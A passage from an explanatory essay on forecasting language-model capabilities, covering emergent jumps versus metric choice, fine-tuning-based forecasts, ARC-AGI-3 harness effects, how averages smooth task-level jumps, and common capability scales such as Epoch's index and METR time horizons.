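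The other objection is that some jumps remain under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. This probability, like accuracy, improved only after a model's loss on its training text had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show a jump when the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

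For exams with lettered options, part of such a threshold could again come from learning the answer format, since a model that can't use the letters will give the correct one a probability of about 25%, whatever it has learned about the subject. But the answer format can't explain every threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. For example, it doesn't explain the copying skill that appeared suddenly in single Pythia runs.

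### Why a smooth measure may not predict accuracy

Even when the log-probability of the right answer improves smoothly, it can be a poor guide to accuracy. Some of the same researchers showed why in a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score:

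1. Take the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options add up to 100%.
4. Count the answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability.

At each step, they calculated how strongly a question's score correlated with the computation used to train the model. On one set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step but only about 40% at the third, and correlations weakened further at the fourth.

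The third step makes performance harder to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if each of three wrong options gets 20%, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets 60%. For any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't fully remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them can overtake the correct one.

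A smoother final score didn't help much either. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all options, was no more closely related to computation than the probabilities from the third step. It had removed jumps in the 2023 paper, but restoring the information about scale lost in the earlier steps is harder. The team suggested also forecasting the probability of every wrong option, question by question, but left open whether anyone could do this accurately enough.

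This makes the log-probability useful mainly as a warning. If it is rising while accuracy is flat, the model is giving the right answer more probability, but accuracy could start to rise soon, late or never, depending on how much probability the model gives the wrong answers.

### Fine-tuning a smaller model

Fine-tuning a small model on a task can raise its accuracy above the floor, which gives the forecaster a curve to fit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to predict when larger models would start doing better than chance without fine-tuning. They describe a task with a bent line instead of a sigmoid curve:

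score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here the loss is the one on the model's training text, B is the floor and A is the slope of the rise. E is the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuning moves E towards weaker models, and more examples move it further. The team fitted this relationship with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted numbers. To forecast an ordinary model, one reduces D to the handful of solved examples in its prompt.

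They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3B model, almost all of which were at chance level, and checked it against 7B and 13B models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted start of the rise was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the actual start. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early the method worked.

| Benchmark | How much more computation the first model above the floor needed |
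|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Forecasting two- to fourfold ahead covers a short distance compared with PaLM's roughly eightfold steps in size. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's successful forecasts from a thousandth of the computation, which were for tasks where the small models already scored above the floor. On GSM8K, one forecast failed, probably because of noise, even though a forecast from weaker checkpoints had succeeded.

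The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also fairly wide. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the team predicted that progress on APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, would begin 0.15 nats beyond the 70B model. A model at that point would have about 325 billion parameters, between four and five times as many. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta released no larger LLaMA 2 model.

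The method predicts where scores rise off the floor, not the curve's midpoint. In the table of invented curves, scores on the steep and shallow tasks both start to rise clearly around the fourth or fifth model, but the curves' midpoints are two steps apart. Giving the model part of the solution, as van Adrichem and colleagues did in 2026, also raises scores above the floor and lets a forecaster fit the whole curve. Neither method removes chance in training, so when a skill's appearance depends on the random seed, the forecast should be a probability.

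### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast scores can rise from near zero. The benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by playing. Three OpenAI models took the test with the same standard harness, the software that presents the game to the model and manages its memory.

| Model | Score with the standard harness |
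|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The first two scores appear in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the third in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Extending the first gain of 7.4 points in a straight line would have given about 15% for Astra. In logits, the two gains are almost identical, at about 3.0 each, and repeating the first would have given 64%. The accuracy of this logistic forecast is probably largely a coincidence. It depends on Astra being exactly as far ahead of Sol as Sol was of GPT-5.5, which nobody could have known in July.

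OpenAI can change a model's size, training text and training methods from one version to the next, so comparing these three scores across versions or months doesn't show how steeply performance rises with size. Once the benchmark existed, developers may also have worked on the skills that the games require.

Differences between setups can be as large as differences between models. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and summarising long histories. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology site TNW, admits that the site's earlier coverage had compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The same kind of harness change had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Even with the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%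 depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. The lowest score came with a little reasoning, and Astra scored 35.2% with none.

The scoring rule could also exaggerate a jump. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels of a game count for more, and the penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline would get about a quarter of the credit for a level. Scores would stay low while agents learned to finish levels but still used many extra actions, and rise quickly once they became efficient.

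ARC Prize had expected such a stage but reports a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as people do. If that is right, the scoring rule explains less of the jump, and progress on single games may really be steep. Testing this would require scores on each game from many models that differ only in scale.

### Does a correlation of zero support fast takeoff?

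The commenter who divided a task's progress into floor, rise and plateau argued that if Vance found zero correlation because tasks improve suddenly, then doing a task at all takes nearly as much computation as doing it as well as possible. The commenter took this as evidence for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities in a short time.

The first step of this argument works only if the curves are steep, and a correlation near zero doesn't show that they are. Gopher's exam scores showed this correlation because the smaller models scored close to chance. Noise that cancels a real trend can also produce a correlation near zero, as can moderately shallow curves with the right mixture of midpoints.

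Even a steep curve, as the commenter used the term, could span up to a hundredfold increase in model size between a task's first improvement and its plateau. If developers increased the size of their models fivefold every year, that would take almost three years.

Even very steep curves produce a sudden jump in overall ability only if many tasks have their midpoints in the same place. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a different ten jump from floor to ceiling at each of ten steps. The gain correlation is then the −0.11 calculated earlier for steep curves, while the average score rises in a straight line. If most of the jumps came at two neighbouring steps, the correlation between the gains at those steps would be strongly negative. So if the curves are steep, a correlation near zero suggests that the midpoints within the range of the three models are scattered, which points towards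 gradual progress on average.

The plot of gains contains no information about midpoints beyond the largest model. If five of the 100 tasks jump at the first step, five at the second and the other 90 at the third, the correlation between the first two gains is −0.05. The plot of those two gains would show the same formless cloud as in the gradual case, even though 90 tasks jump at the next step. A fast takeoff might also depend more on a few abilities, such as doing AI research, than on the average of many tasks. A plot of gains on exam subjects can't show where the midpoints for those abilities are.

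## Averages and shared capability scales

Average scores over many tasks usually rise smoothly, even when scores on single tasks don't. For example, Epoch AI's S-shaped curves predicted whole-benchmark averages to within about 6 points one order of magnitude ahead. Both explanations of Vance's result predict this smoothness, so it doesn't favour either one.

### Why averages are smooth

The table has eight invented tasks. On each noisy task, the three models' true abilities are 30%, 50% and 70%, but every score is off by a few points. Scores on the steep tasks have no error, and on each task they jump from 10% to 90% at a different model size.

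| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy 1 | 36% | 47% | 71% |
| Noisy 2 | 27% | 58% | 66% |
| Noisy 3 | 25% | 49% | 77% |
| Noisy 4 | 32% | 46% | 66% |
| **Average of noisy tasks** | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Steep 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Steep 2 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Steep 3 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Steep 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Average of steep tasks** | 30% | 50% | 70% |

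The two groups of tasks have identical averages, and both have a negative gain correlation (−0.57 for the noisy tasks and −0.33 for the steep ones), so only the separate scores show the difference between them.

The errors in the noisy group cancel exactly, which real errors rarely do. But if N tasks have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of σ/√N. For MMLU's 57 subjects, a standard deviation of 4.4 points per subject shrinks to 0.6 points in the average. Persistent random gains shrink in the same way, so a random walk on every task can also produce a steady average.

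Errors that affect many tasks together don't shrink as much. If the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the errors in different subjects have a correlation (ρ) of only 0.1, the error in the 57-subject average is 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 if they are uncorrelated, and adding more subjects can't bring it below 1.4. Luck in training can cause such shared errors.

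When task curves are steep, their average can rise smoothly without any noise cancelling out. If every task jumps at its midpoint, the average score depends only on the share of tasks whose midpoints the model has passed. Suppose each task's curve has a growth rate of 8 per step between models, and the midpoints are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two steps. Each task climbs from 12% to 88% in half a step, but the average takes nearly five steps to make the same climb. Making the curves ten times steeper would hardly change the average, because the width of its climb comes almost entirely from the spread of the midpoints.

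A smooth average therefore doesn't help distinguish noise from scattered sigmoid curves. A sudden jump in the average would be more informative, because it occurs only when many tasks share a midpoint or an obstacle, such as having to answer with a letter.

### When an average follows a single logistic curve

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the average over many uneven tasks follows one particular curve very closely. It tested five AI agents on 134 long tasks, including software engineering, scientific problems, formal proofs and games. Each agent worked on each task three times, for 12 hours each time, and could submit attempts and learn from the feedback. The horizontal axis is therefore how long an agent has worked, not model size, but averaging works the same way on either axis.

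Many single tasks had long plateaus followed by abrupt breakthroughs. The average over all 134 closely followed this curve:

score = S / (1 + (t₀/t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the average reaches half the ceiling, and β is the growth rate. The team calls this curve a log-sigmoid because it is a logistic function of the logarithm of time, with a floor of 0. The R² was at least 0.997 for every agent, and the fit improved steadily as the team averaged more tasks. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error below 1 point.

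Such a high R² is less impressive than it sounds, because the team counted each agent's best score so far, which can't fall, and averaging removed most of the remaining bumps. Even a straight line against the logarithm of time had a typical error of only 0.72 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. Three other S-shaped curves had errors of about 0.40. One of these, the cumulative normal curve, is exactly what the average of many very steep tasks would follow if the logarithms of their midpoints were normally distributed. The averages alone therefore can't show whether the typical task improves gradually or jumps.

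The team also offers a theory of why the curve should be logistic. It treats a task as a network of many small parts, each worth a little of the score, where solving one part makes related parts easier. If x is the share already solved, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), because progress needs both solved parts to build on and unsolved parts to work on. This growth rate produces a logistic curve. The time axis is logarithmic because, in the theory, each level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching an agent has to do.

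For the average of many such tasks to follow a single logistic curve, the tasks must also have nearly the same midpoint and nearly the same growth rate. The reason is a simple identity:

average of x(1 − x) = x̄(1 − x̄) − variance of x between tasks

where x̄ is the average of x. If two tasks are both half solved, x(1 − x) is 0.25 for each. If one is 10% solved and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but x(1 − x) is only 0.09 for each. With equal growth rates, the average then rises just over a third as fast.

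If the tasks' midpoints are widely scattered, the average can be smooth and S-shaped, but it may not be logistic. Its fitted midpoint and growth rate then describe the mixture of tasks during the period measured. Adding harder tasks would change both numbers even if the agents learned just as before. A forecaster who applied the average's growth rate to a single task could expect years of gradual improvement when performance on that task is about to jump.

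### One scale for many benchmarks

Averaging discards the differences between tasks that Vance wanted to predict. Another method keeps them by giving each task its own curve and placing all models on a common scale of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with whole benchmarks as the tasks. Epoch AI uses their formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index:

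score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the familiar logistic curve from 0 to 100%, with midpoint D and growth rate α. The horizontal axis now shows capability instead of model size, so companies don't have to reveal how large their models are.

The slope of a benchmark's curve depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a shallow curve, as does an average over tasks with scattered midpoints.

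Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fitting procedure starts with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty and slope for every benchmark, then adjusts these values to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values. Models don't need a score on every benchmark, and about four-fifths of the possible scores are missing. But the benchmarks must have enough models in common to link them, so the team left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

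The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does doubling both while halving the slopes. The team therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.97, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting has 2.65.

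### Learning a midpoint from other models

Suppose GPT-4 scores 10% on a new benchmark and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 35%. The logits of these scores are −2.20 and −0.62, and the models' capabilities, estimated from other benchmarks, differ by 0.37. The slope is therefore 1.58/0.37, or about 4.3, and the midpoint is about 2.1. The formula then predicts a score of 91% for GPT-5, which hasn't yet been tested on the benchmark.

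A forecast based on two scores is fragile. If GPT-4 had scored 5% instead of 10%, the prediction would have been 97%, and if it had scored 15%, the prediction would have been 81%. But scores from any company's models can add points to the curve, just as GPT-3's scores were informative about Gopher's gains.

The method still needs some scores above the floor. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores fall on the flat part of the curve. The formula also sets the floor at 0% for every benchmark, so on multiple-choice tests the estimated slope can be distorted in the same way as Vance's logits.

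### How well the index predicts

Ho and colleagues tested the formula with ten-fold cross-validation, in which they hid a tenth of the scores, predicted them from the rest and repeated this for each tenth. The R² was 0.86, and the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 points. However, Ye and colleagues found that scores hidden at random were far easier to predict than those of the largest PaLM model.

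A line that stays flat at 0%, rises straight to 100% and then stays flat did just as well, with an R² of 0.87. The result therefore supports the idea that benchmarks have stable difficulties, but not the sigmoid shape in particular.

An R² for scores also doesn't measure how well gains can be predicted, which was Vance's question. If the errors in two models' predicted scores were independent, a typical error of 10 points in each would become 14 points in the gain. Whether a forecast with that error is useful depends on the benchmark's slope. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year in the team's data. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, an increase of 0.55 around the midpoint raises the score by 50 points, so the forecast is still useful. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the same increase raises the score by only 14 points, which is about the size of the error.

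Ho and colleagues also extended the trend in the leading models' capability from September 2024 and compared this forecast with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low. They attribute this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and say they chose the date to make the test as hard as possible. The result is reassuring about the overall trend, but the test didn't cover forecasts for single benchmarks.

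In the same data, two straight lines fit the trend best with the break at April 2024. The leading models' yearly gain rose from 0.35 units before that date to 0.69 after it. But the procedure also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the acceleration is less certain than it looks.

The published index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4. In a September 2026 analysis of the index, Epoch AI estimated that the leading models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. That is roughly 0.6 units a year on the original paper's scale, close to the paper's estimate of 0.55.

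### Several capabilities instead of one

An earlier method gave each model more than one number. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

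The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first resembled general ability, the second emphasised maths and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. To predict another task, Ruan and colleagues used these three numbers together:

logit of score = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's capabilities, and the other numbers belong to the task. Within each model family, each capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

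S = θ × log(computation) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. This could explain why a curve fitted to one family works poorly on another even if the tasks' difficulties haven't changed.

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted each task's parameters on 47 weaker models and tested the fit on 30 stronger ones. Their tasks included four from BIG-bench known for sudden improvement: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they used only the weakest of the 47 models for the fit, because too many of the others already had nearly perfect scores.

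With dozens of models from many families, the supposed jumps looked like smooth, steep sigmoid curves. Predictions from the three capabilities were much more accurate than predictions from training computation alone, even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted these models' scores well too, so it is unlikely that the team had just tuned its method to the original models.

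These results favour smooth curves over pure noise for those tasks, but they don't mean that anyone could have forecast the strong models' scores before training them. The team calculated each strong model's capabilities from its own results on the standard benchmarks. Forecasting an untrained model's scores requires first predicting its capabilities from the planned amount of computation, which adds another source of error.

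### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR estimates difficulty without using any model's scores. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, which took from one second to 30 hours, and estimated the remaining times themselves. They then fitted a logistic curve to each AI agent's successes and failures:

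probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Longer tasks count as harder, so log t replaces D in Epoch's formula and log h replaces C. But the slope β varies by agent rather than by task, so an agent has the same predicted chance of success on any two tasks of the same length. This makes the formula less flexible, but it can predict an agent's chance of success on a task that no AI system has tried.

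The logarithm of the time a task takes people explained about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across all the models. That figure is high in large part because the tasks vary so much in length. A task that takes a person two seconds is very likely to be easier for a model than one that takes eight hours, but length helps much less in predicting which of two tasks of about an hour is easier. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models. At a given length, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment.

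The variation at each length also affects the slope of the fitted curve. Agents' horizons for an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With a factor of five, tasks must become about a hundred times longer for the fitted probability of success to fall from 88% to 12%. The curve could be this shallow because agents succeed on only some attempts at each task, or because they always solve some tasks of a given length and never solve others. The slope therefore doesn't show how suddenly agents become able to do a particular task.

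Measures of overall AI progress based on task length and on benchmark scores broadly agree. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A common scale contains information that most single benchmarks lack, even though METR's tasks are mainly about software.

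METR now has trouble measuring the most capable agents. Its method estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which requires enough tasks the agent fails at. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which doesn't show how much further the model's abilities extend.

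### Why one number is not enough

In the Epoch study of 38 benchmarks, some prediction errors vary with the company that made the model. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models with images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, but Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies focus on different skills.

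They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that used essentially the same data and found a second component after general capability. Burnham called it "Claudiness", a profile of strong programming but weak vision and maths common in Claude models. Ruan and colleagues' second and third components also show that models differ in more than overall strength.

Such differences can look like noise in a plot of gains. Suppose two models each have a capability of 2.0, and a programming benchmark has a midpoint of 2.0 and a slope of 4. Epoch's formula predicts 50% for both. But if one model's programming ability is equivalent to a capability of 1.8 and the other's to 2.2, they will score 31% and 69%. The plot would show a gain of 38 points from the first model to the second, even though their general capability is the same. On a vision benchmark, the second model might score lower than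 the first.

Unlike measurement noise, this difference would appear again if someone repeated both tests. A forecaster who follows one company's models can partly correct for it, because a strength shared by two successive models mostly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The correction fails when the company changes its priorities or when the next model comes from a competitor.

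Adding a second capability to the formula would help, but it would require another number for each model and each benchmark. The single-capability version already estimates 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, and a second capability would add roughly 200 more numbers. A newly released benchmark with only a few scores would provide very little information for estimating its additional number.
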